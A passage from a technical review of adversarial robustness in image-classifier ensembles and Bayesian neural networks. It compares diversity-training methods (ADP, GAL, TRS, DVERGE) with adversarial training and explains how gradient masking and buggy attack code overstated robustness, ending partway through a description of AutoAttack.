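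A very small gradient doesn't stop FGSM either, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it moves a pixel by the full ε whether the corresponding entry is 0.01 or 10⁻²⁰. The usual form of PGD also uses signs. A single network can have tiny loss gradients simply because it is confident. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.999999, its loss gradient is a millionth as long as its margin gradient, but the attacker can still use the signs to lower the margin.

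Tiny gradients become a problem for the attacker when the computer rounds them to zero or when their signs reflect chance. If a BNN draws new networks for each prediction and the expected gradient is nearly zero, the attacker's gradient depends mainly on which networks he sampled. The resulting perturbation may have little effect on the next set of networks.

### A larger minimum perturbation or a failed search

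Each image has a smallest ε at which some permitted perturbation fools the ensemble, but a particular attack may need a larger ε to find one. Diversity can raise that minimum, or it can leave the minimum unchanged and make the attack less likely to find a perturbation that works. In either case, an attack at ε = 0.01 may find nothing.

The minimum perturbation needed for an attack rises if the averaged margin has a small gradient throughout the ε-ball. If the L1 norm of that gradient never exceeds K in the ball, no perturbation smaller than g(x)/K can change which of the two classes scores higher. For linear classifiers, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the first-order estimate is exact and conflicting weights make the ensemble more robust. The gradients of deep networks vary from point to point, so a small averaged gradient at x suggests robustness, but a guarantee requires a bound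 over the whole ball.

Summing the members' logits can make a gradient attack fail without changing the size of the smallest perturbation that would succeed. Suppose each member's logit for the correct class is 2 higher than its logit for the wrong class. With 10 members, the summed logits differ by 20, and the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With 100 members, that probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the attack calculates its cross-entropy loss from these probabilities, the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM does not change the input. Dividing the summed logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing the ensemble's decisions.

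Whether this affected HyperGAN depends on how the attack code calculated the loss. It cannot be the whole explanation, because it would stop FGSM at every radius, and Ratzlaff and Li imply that they found adversarial examples with larger perturbations against large ensembles. But it does happen in practice: Feng and colleagues found that numerical errors had removed many of the gradients in Carbone's attack experiments, though they do not dispute the theory for infinite networks.

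They also compared BNNs with single networks over a range of radii smaller than the usual ones and found no significant difference in robust accuracy. If averaging had substantially raised the minimum perturbation in those BNNs, they should have been more robust than single networks at small radii, where many images are close to the limit. The gradients of independently trained networks, or of HyperGAN's networks, might conflict more than those of networks sampled from one BNN, and averaging would then help more.

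## Does training an ensemble for diversity make it robust?

Several groups have trained ensembles for diversity, hoping that one perturbation would then fool fewer members. The best of these ensembles resist attacks crafted on other networks much better than ordinary ensembles do. But an attacker with full access to the members can still fool the ensemble on nearly every image at the usual perturbation radius for CIFAR-10. Ensembles trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, still classify about half the images correctly under attack at that radius.

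### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

The members of an ensemble can agree on the right class and still differ about which wrong classes are plausible. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, encourage this kind of difference with a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). They train all the members together and minimise

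Σₘ Lₘ − α · H[p̄] − β · log D

where Lₘ is the cross-entropy loss of member m, H[p̄] is the predictive entropy, and α and β set the strength of the two rewards. To calculate D, take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale them to form a vector of length 1. D is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors. It is 0 if both divide their remaining probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they favour entirely different wrong classes.

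Because of the scaling, D does not depend on the total probability of the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues prove that if α is zero, the best solution still gives the true class all the probability, as in ordinary training. The entropy term is therefore needed to reward the ensemble for leaving some probability on the wrong classes.

Training for diversity raises the entropy of clean images, which an entropy detector needs to be low. In the experiments' setting of three networks, ten classes and α = 2, the paper's equations give an optimum where each network assigns a probability of about 0.59 to the true class and divides the other 0.41 among three wrong classes of its own. The averaged prediction on a clean training image then has an entropy of 1.58 nats, out of a possible 2.30, and the mutual information is 0.45. Real networks only approximate this optimum.

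Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. With five networks, ADP left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.8% against 93.6% for an ordinary ensemble, and raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01 from 37.4% to 44.2%. With three networks, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 23.4% to 48.4%. A version with only the entropy term reached 43.2%, so about 20 of the 25 points came without any explicit reward for D. But that version also had a much higher D than the ordinary ensemble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

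They also used D as a detection score on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, and reported that it worked for ADP ensembles. For this test they made the attacks much stronger than in the accuracy tests, so that nearly every attack succeeded. The result therefore does not show how well D detects perturbations as small as 0.01. The attacks were also standard ones, not designed to keep D at a normal value.

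### How ADP's accuracy fell to zero

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the three-network ADP ensemble again in 2020, using the released code and weights. They kept ε at 0.01 and improved only the search for adversarial perturbations.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
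| A different attack (B&B) on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several more B&B attempts | 0% |

The original results contained some warning signs. BIM, which starts at the clean image, did more damage than PGD, which differs only in starting at a random point. ADP also appeared to beat adversarial training in some tests. Under BIM at ε = 0.02, its accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 27.8% for an ensemble trained on PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues thought such an advantage unlikely and suspected that ten steps were too few. The paper's many attacks were also less reassuring than they seemed, because BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that when one fails, the others probably will too.

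The step size helps to explain why BIM did better. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by ε, which is just enough to take it from its original value, where BIM starts, to the edge of the ball. But PGD starts at a random point, and a pixel that starts at the wrong edge has to move 2ε. If the starting points are uniformly random and the best direction never changes, PGD's pixels end up on average only three quarters of the way from their original values to the best edge, while BIM's reach it. Tripling the step size lets PGD move a pixel by up to 3ε, which is enough from any starting point.

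PGD with more steps and restarts still left 7% of the images correctly classified. The Brendel & Bethge (B&B) attack starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, here one made by PGD at ε = 0.15, and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the clean image. This attack found adversarial examples for the remaining images, so the ensemble had no robustness at ε = 0.01.

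ADP does seem to make adversarial examples harder to find. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained their own ADP ensembles and attacked them with 50-step PGD from five random starts. At ε = 0.01, an ensemble of three ADP networks kept 9.3% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for an ensemble of three ordinary networks. Given the B&B result, the eight-point difference is probably because PGD failed more often to find adversarial examples, not because the images had none.

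### GAL: gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi train on the input gradients directly. For every pair of members, they compute the cosine between the gradients of the two losses, then add a penalty called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b)), summed over all pairs a < b

The exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs the most weight, so GAL is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any pair. The full training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL. Training also includes copies of the images with added Gaussian noise, to control the gradients near the original images as well as at them.

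The lowest possible GAL would not guarantee robustness. For five networks, GAL is lowest when every pair of gradients has a cosine of −0.25. If the gradients are also equally long, they average to zero at the clean image, but an adversarial example could still exist nearby.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks, which they generated on a separate ensemble of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the most successful of five attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ensemble of five ordinary ResNet-20 networks and 50.0% for an ensemble of five trained with GAL. At ε = 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL training lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%.

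They also tried ensemble adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples made on an already trained network to the training data. On its own, this method was more accurate than GAL both under the most successful attack at ε = 0.03 (65.9%) and on clean images (87.9%). Combining it with GAL raised accuracy under attack to 71.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.7%.

When Yang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to five GAL networks, accuracy was 32.2% at ε = 0.01 and 0.5% at ε = 0.03. GAL improves on an ordinary ensemble at the smaller radius but gives almost no protection at the larger one. Under their transfer attacks at ε = 0.03, the same kind of ensemble had 33.3% accuracy, so most of its apparent robustness at that radius depended on the attacker not having the members' gradients.

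### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Gradients at one image say little about the rest of the ε-ball if they change quickly from point to point. Suppose an attacker can move an image in two perpendicular directions, by amounts s and t, and two networks have these margins for the true class:

Network A: 1 − s + 0.01 sin(100t)

Network B: 1 − s − 0.01 sin(100t)

At the starting image, where s = t = 0, the gradients (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are perpendicular. An attacker who moves against A's initial gradient increases s and decreases t by equal amounts. When s reaches 1.02, both margins are negative, so the attack on A also fools B. The two networks have almost the same decision boundary, and only a tiny, rapid ripple makes their gradients perpendicular at the start.

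With straight slopes in place of the ripples, the margins are 1 − s + t and 1 − s − t, and the gradients at the starting image are unchanged. The attack on A now succeeds once s passes 0.5, but B's margin stays at 1 however far the attacker goes. Perpendicular gradients prevent transfer here because they stay perpendicular everywhere.

*TRS* (2021) makes the argument general. A network is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, so a small β means that the gradient changes slowly. For an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class, the paper proves that the probability of fooling both of two β-smooth networks is at most

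(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on clean data, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either network has for the attacker's chosen class on a clean input. B is a limit on the length of the gradients, S is the largest cosine between them at any input, and ε is an L2 radius.

Lowering S from 1 to 0 reduces the factor in round brackets by only about 15%, from 2 to 1.71, whereas halving B halves the whole term. The bound therefore depends at least as much on the gradients being short as on their being different from each other. The last term, βε², accounts for changes in the gradients as the attacker moves away from the image.

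### Adding smoothness to diversity

The training method in *TRS*, also called TRS (Transferability Reduced Smooth), penalises two quantities for each pair of networks. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients, which is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. *TRS* uses the absolute value to avoid rewarding opposite gradients, which it treats as a sign that the two networks contradict each other. The second is the largest combined length of the two gradients that a PGD search can find near each training image.

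The paper compares the full method with two other versions. One penalises only the cosine, and the other also penalises gradient length, but only at the training images. These are the robust accuracies on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD.

| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 71.7% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 35.7% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Cosine only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
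| Cosine and gradient length at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| TRS | 95.6% | 93.0% | 85.1% |

FGSM can greatly overstate robustness. The cosine-only ensemble classified about two thirds of the images correctly after FGSM's single gradient step, but none after 50 steps. Penalising the gradient length made the ensemble much more robust, and searching for long gradients around each image brought another large improvement.

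Much of this improvement may have little to do with diversity, since a penalty on gradient length can also make a single network more robust. In the paper's separate tests of the two penalties, both were important, but smoothness contributed slightly more. Like adversarial training, TRS uses PGD to search the neighbourhood of each training image, but it searches for long gradients rather than high loss.

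On CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 and 15.1% at ε = 0.02. Its robustness on MNIST also doesn't extend to every attack. At its strongest setting, an elastic-net attack, which keeps the total change small instead of limiting the change to each pixel, reduced the ensemble's MNIST accuracy to 1.4%.

### DVERGE: different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues start from the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change under slight noise. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Their method, DVERGE, teaches each network not to share the others' weaknesses. Suppose that one training image shows a cat and another shows a truck:

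1. Search with PGD for a slightly changed truck image that produces nearly the same internal features in network A as the cat does.
2. Train every other network to label this image as a truck.
3. Do the same for each of the other networks in turn.

The changed image still looks like a truck to a person, but network A tends to classify it as a cat. It is therefore an adversarial example for A, and the other networks learn to classify it as a truck. Adversarial training would teach A to do the same. DVERGE does not, so A can remain vulnerable, which helps preserve accuracy on clean images.

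This greatly reduced transfer between members. At ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member of a three-network DVERGE ensemble also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three GAL networks. But in one five-network DVERGE ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained with larger perturbations, 79% of attacks on one network transferred to another.

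Low transfer between members did not make the ensemble hard to attack as a whole. When PGD targeted the averaged prediction of three DVERGE networks at ε = 0.03, accuracy fell to 2.2%. Each member still has its own weaknesses, and an attack on the average can exploit several at once, as it can when the members' gradients are perpendicular.

DVERGE works best against attackers who lack access to the ensemble. Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the DVERGE ensemble classified all 30 correctly. At ε = 0.03, an ensemble of five DVERGE networks kept 55.0% accuracy under this test. Accuracy fell to 26.7% when the attacker trained the substitute ensembles with DVERGE, so keeping the weights secret protects less against an attacker who knows the training method.

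### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes a defence that uses one network instead of several separately trained ones. As *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it, the defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise before and after scaling each one back up, and gives the stack to the network. Several intermediate layers then produce their own class scores. The defence can average these scores or combine them with CrossMax, a rule meant to be harder to manipulate than a mean.

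Here the diversity comes from resolution, depth and noise. The members are not independent, because the later layers receive their input from the earlier ones. The noise also makes the defence harder to test, because a perturbation that works on one pass may fail on the next, as with a BNN that draws new networks for each prediction. Averaging gradients over many passes gives the attack a more reliable direction. Without averaging, an attack may fail more because of the noise than because the model is robust.

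### Diversity against adversarial training

Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles on ten-step PGD examples made against the whole ensemble at ε = 8/255, so training for diversity can be compared directly with adversarial training. The accuracies below are for five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, and the training times are for three networks on one graphics processor. The value ε = 0.03 is close to the 8/255 used in adversarial training.

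| Training | Clean images | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 hours |
| ADP | 93.2% | 11.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.0 hours |
| GAL | 91.1% | 32.2% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 7.5 hours |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 47.7% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 10.5 hours |
| Adversarial | 78.6% | 69.6% | 48.5% | 73.8% | 11.5 hours |
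| DVERGE and adversarial | 83.4% | 73.2% | 42.2% | 76.6% | not reported |

DVERGE and adversarial training take about the same amount of compute, but adversarial training gives much more white-box robustness. At ε = 0.03, it raises accuracy by nearly 49 points over an ordinary ensemble, while DVERGE raises it by 5. At ε = 0.01, the gains are 68 and 46 points. ADP takes far less compute to train, but its gain at ε = 0.01 is small, and a better search for adversarial examples has removed gains of this kind.

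Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 15 points, while DVERGE lowers it by only 2, so which method is better depends on the size of the attack and what the attacker knows. Under transfer attacks, DVERGE is more accurate at ε = 0.01 (83.8% vs. 77.8%) but less accurate at ε = 0.02 (71.8% vs. 76.1%). Under white-box attacks, adversarial training is already far more accurate at ε = 0.01. If accuracy fell linearly between ε = 0 and ε = 0.01, the two methods would be equally accurate at about ε = 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255.

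This comparison did not include TRS, but in another paper TRS kept 50.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 15.1% at ε = 0.02. Three networks with adversarial training kept 69.1% and 59.2%. Small differences between results from different papers mean little, but the two papers reported almost the same accuracy for DVERGE at ε = 0.01, 37.1% and 37.4%.

Adding networks to an ensemble helps some methods much more than others. Going from three networks to eight raised DVERGE's white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 37.4% to 56.5%, and GAL's from 9.3% to 38.8%. With adversarial training, accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 70.9%, so three networks give nearly all the benefit. Ordinary ensembles rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. Even eight independently trained networks can therefore be easy to fool at this radius, since PGD can find a successful perturbation for almost every CIFAR-10 image. This doesn't contradict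 the HyperGAN remark about the same radius, which concerned MNIST and much larger ensembles.

Diversity can still help when combined with adversarial training. Adding DVERGE raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 by nearly 4, but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 by about 6. Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, since using more of it for diverse non-robust features leaves less for features that survive larger perturbations.

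## What does a failed FGSM or PGD attack prove?

When FGSM or PGD finds a small perturbation that fools an ensemble, the ensemble is vulnerable at that radius. A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be far too high if the attack searched badly. For example, Carbone and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 96% to 97% for BNNs on MNIST. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the attack code and measured 2.2% after correcting them, though at a larger radius.

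### Successes and failures as evidence

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by confirming that no pixel has changed by more than ε and then running the ensemble on the image. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the image, so a poor loss function or a badly chosen step size can't invalidate the result. If the model draws new networks for each prediction, the checker should repeat the test over many draws.

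A failed attack produces no adversarial example to check, so judging how much the failure means requires examining the search itself. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender must show that no attack can work, whereas an attacker needs only one that does.

True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one. An attack that succeeds at ε = 0.01 therefore also counts as a success at ε = 0.3, but a success at 0.3 does not show that the model can be fooled at 0.01.

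### How gradients can mislead an attack

Gradient masking leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of a defence makes this inevitable. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no derivative or because of numerical instability.
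- Stochastic gradients change from one calculation to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients are too large or too small to use. They often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in as the next input.

An attacker can often work around these problems. If one component has no useful derivative, he can run the real component when computing the model's output and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the model is random, he can average the gradient over many draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences presented at a 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, which didn't rely on obfuscated gradients,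 kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

### A saturated softmax

Very large logits can also cause gradient masking, as in an ensemble that sums its members' logits. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient shows why. If z is a logit, p a probability and y the true class, then

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is nearly certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so both terms are small.

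Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 10, 6 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its margin over the second class is 4, and the L1 norm of the margin's gradient is 1,000, so to first order the network has an adversarial example at ε = 0.004. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the network's decisions and the required ε unchanged, but the loss gradient changes a great deal:

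| Logits | Probability of second class | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 | 0.018 | usable |
| 50, 30, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | the true class's term is exactly zero |
| 300, 180, 0 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | every entry is exactly zero |

In the middle row, the computer rounds p_y to 1, so the attack changes the image to raise the wrong class's logit, regardless of the effect on the true class's logit. If the two logits depend on the same pixels in similar ways, the attack may raise both and achieve little. In the last row, FGSM leaves the image unchanged. PGD also stays at its starting point wherever the gap between the logits is this large, so taking more steps hardly changes the measured robust accuracy.

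In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on a published CIFAR-10 defence, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits did not change the classifier's decisions, but it gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

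### Warning signs in Carbone's experiment

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack's gradients may be misleading:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradients, does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
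- A much larger ε doesn't increase the success rate.

They caution that these signs may not reveal every case. Two of them appear in the results that Carbone and colleagues published. Their theorem predicts that gradients cancel across an idealised BNN, and they wanted to know whether the signs of the tiny remaining gradients still helped an attacker. They therefore compared FGSM and PGD with an attack that moves each pixel up or down by ε at random. They used 500 images, ε = 0.1, 250 sampled networks and 15 steps of PGD with one restart. These are the accuracies they reported:

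| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random signs did more damage than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. In the last row, the usual order was reversed, and PGD, normally the strongest of the three, did the least damage. Carbone and colleagues took the results as evidence that vanishing gradients make FGSM and PGD ineffective. They may be right, but that doesn't make the BNNs robust. The random perturbations lie within the same ε-ball, so the true robust accuracy in the first row is at most 85%, regardless of the accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

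An image is robust only if it survives every attack, so the bound drops further if the attacks succeed on different images. In the first row, the three attacks caused errors on 15%, 4% and 3% of the images. If these errors never overlapped, only 78% of the images would survive all three attacks.

A linear model shows why success with random signs is informative. Take the earlier image, with a margin of 8 and a gradient L1 norm of 2,000, and suppose that all 784 pixels contribute equally to the gradient. FGSM needs ε = 0.004 to change the answer. With random signs, most of the pixel changes cancel, so the chance of changing the answer is less than one in 10²⁷ at ε = 0.01 and about 13% at ε = 0.1. The second figure is similar to the error rate that Carbone and colleagues found with random signs. On a linear model where random signs succeed 13% of the time, FGSM succeeds every time. A BNN isn't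 linear, so the comparison is only a guide, but it suggests that FGSM and PGD were missing many perturbations that a sound search would have found.

The MNIST network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correctly classified about 95% of unperturbed test images and 96% to 97% of images under attack. With only 500 images, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but FGSM and PGD did not visibly reduce accuracy. This is another clue that they may have left most of the images unchanged.

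### The errors in the attack code

When Feng and colleagues examined the code, they found three problems that could weaken the attacks. The BNNs produced very large logits, and numerical overflow reduced the gradient to zero for a large share of the images. FGSM doesn't move a pixel whose gradient is zero, whereas the random attack moves every pixel by the full ε, which explains how random signs could do more damage than FGSM.

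The code also applied the softmax twice, as in the cats-and-dogs test. With ten classes, a second softmax confines the cross-entropy loss to between 1.46 and 2.46 nats. The gradient then shrinks whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient stays large when the model is confidently wrong.

Finally, the attack averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. This can direct most of the effort at members that are already wrong. Suppose three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 in a two-class problem. The average is 0.60, so the ensemble is still right, and the attacker needs to change the output of at least one of the first two networks. Averaging the separate losses puts 83% of the weight on the margin gradient of the third network,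 which is already fooled, while attacking the averaged prediction puts more than 99% of the weight on the margin gradients of the other two.

To correct the attack, Feng and colleagues removed the extra softmax, attacked the averaged prediction and divided the logits by 100 while searching for perturbations. They then tested the resulting images on the BNN with its original logits, and the attack still worked.

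| MNIST model | Reported: FGSM | Reported: PGD | Re-evaluated: clean | Re-evaluated: FGSM | Re-evaluated: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.1% |

### The change of radius

Carbone and colleagues report using ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues report ε = 0.3 in the appendix to their re-evaluation, and they ran 40 steps of PGD instead of 15. The released attack function defaults to 0.3, which may have contributed to the difference in radius. The fall from 97.0% to 2.2% therefore reflects a larger radius and a longer search as well as the corrections. It proves that these BNNs are not robust at ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST radius, but their accuracy at ε = 0.1 remains unknown beyond the 85% bound from random signs.

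Other corrections by Feng and colleagues hold the radius fixed. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a training penalty in 2021 to make BNNs more robust. Their evaluation code computed the attack's gradient from one randomly chosen network, and it used a PGD step size of at least 10,000 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A step that large throws every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of the ball or the other, so PGD can't make small adjustments. Correcting the code lowered MNIST accuracy at both radii tested:

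| Attack | ε = 0.16, original | ε = 0.16, corrected | ε = 0.3, original | ε = 0.3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.2% | 24.0% | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| PGD, 15 steps | 11.4% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Feng and colleagues found the doubled softmax and averaged gradients again in a 2021 method for training BNNs with robustness guarantees. With these errors, a BNN sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an apparent accuracy of 40% on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, but they would expect about 6% under a correct attack. Such errors can therefore change measured accuracy by tens of percentage points at the same radius.

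In their later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues report new results at ε = 0.1, where BNNs still do better. PGD cut the accuracy of a single MNIST network from 98.4% to 33.4%, but a BNN sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell only from 91.4% to 86.4%. A BNN trained by variational inference fell from 97.4% to 50.8%. As expected, PGD now does more damage than FGSM to all three models. Feng and colleagues re-evaluated the earlier figures of 96% and 97%, so their work doesn't settle whether this newer advantage is real. But the new results are based on FGSM, 15-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which uses a different loss. All three attacks follow gradients, so masking could weaken them all.

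Bortolussi and colleagues also tried the ZOO attack, which estimates gradients by changing the input slightly and comparing the model's outputs. ZOO did much less damage to the BNNs than to single networks. But they chose a different ε for each training method according to its average robustness, so they didn't compare the methods at equal radii. ZOO can also fail on a saturated model, because if two outputs round to the same number, the estimated gradient is zero.

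### BNNs against single networks

The corrected attack also allows a fair comparison between BNNs and ordinary single networks. Feng and colleagues trained both with the same four-layer design and attacked them with FGSM and 40-step PGD. Each attack step on a BNN used the average of 10 sampled networks, and the final prediction used the average of 100.

| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3: FGSM | MNIST, ε = 0.3: PGD | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1: FGSM | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1: PGD |
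|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4% | 0.6% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Variational (weights) | 2.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Variational (functions) | 41.9% | 0.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Single network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

The methods' accuracies differ widely under FGSM. On MNIST, the two kinds of variational inference were 39 percentage points apart under FGSM, but both had 0.6% accuracy under PGD. No BNN did better than the single network under PGD on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the larger BNNs had between 4% and 5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255.

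Feng and colleagues ran only gradient attacks in this comparison. They didn't need AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, because PGD had already broken every BNN. They did not tune the attack to reach zero, although they believed it could.

But these radii are too large to test the HyperGAN remark, because nearly every image fails. The comparison at smaller radii is more relevant, and there BNNs had no marked advantage over single networks.

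Feng and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, length of training and variance of the BNN's prior, then compared the range of results for each type of model. At the largest radius, these settings made almost no difference because every model failed. At small radii, the training settings and random seed had a substantial effect on robust accuracy, so comparing one ensemble with one network at ε = 0.01 could produce a sizeable gap unrelated to averaging.

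The lack of a marked advantage is evidence against the claim that averaging many networks generally makes small adversarial perturbations hard to find. It suggests that either the sampled networks' gradients are too similar to cancel much or PGD finds better directions after its first step.

The remark about HyperGAN still needs a test on HyperGAN's own networks. That test should cover several training runs and divide the summed logits by the number of networks, so that a larger ensemble doesn't also have a more saturated softmax.

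### More steps, larger radii and other losses

The simplest way to improve a failed attack is to use more steps and restarts, which exposed much of the weakness in the ADP ensemble. But the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better final results.

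Running the attack at a larger radius tests whether it works. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey. A model that gives identical images identical labels can then be right on only one class, about a tenth of MNIST. If PGD still leaves 90% accuracy at that radius, the search has failed. Feng and colleagues recommend this test and also suggest attacking a few fixed networks drawn from the BNN, so that random sampling doesn't disturb the search. The gradients should not vanish at any stage of the attack.

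Changing the loss helps when cross-entropy saturates. Croce and Hein propose the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 10, 6 and 0, with the first class correct, DLR is −4/10 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 30 gives −120/300, which is also −0.4. The attack therefore follows the same slope in every row of the earlier table. DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the image, so raising it leads towards an adversarial example.

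Croce and Hein also designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The user chooses only the number of steps.

The loss made more difference than the step rule. Across 43 models, average accuracy under the version of ordinary PGD that was most often the strongest was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. Under APGD, it was 54.0% and 48.5%. For models with severe masking, changing the loss can make a much larger difference than it does on average.

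Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, combine the two losses. Their attack uses cross-entropy for its first gradient, then takes a few steps away from the class ranked tenth, and uses DLR for the rest. They compared it with targeted APGD, which tries several wrong classes in turn. These are the accuracies left on three networks built for robustness, all at ε = 8/255:

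| Dataset | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Combined attack | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 68.2% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 39.6% | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.4% | 32.5% | 31.4% | 31.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined attack took 275 seconds and targeted APGD took 1,938, but the final accuracies were nearly the same. A better choice of loss therefore made most of the extra computation unnecessary. Even for these models, whose robustness is largely genuine, attacks using only cross-entropy overstated accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

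### AutoAttack

Because similar attacks tend to fail together, Croce and Hein combined four different ones in AutoAttack:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
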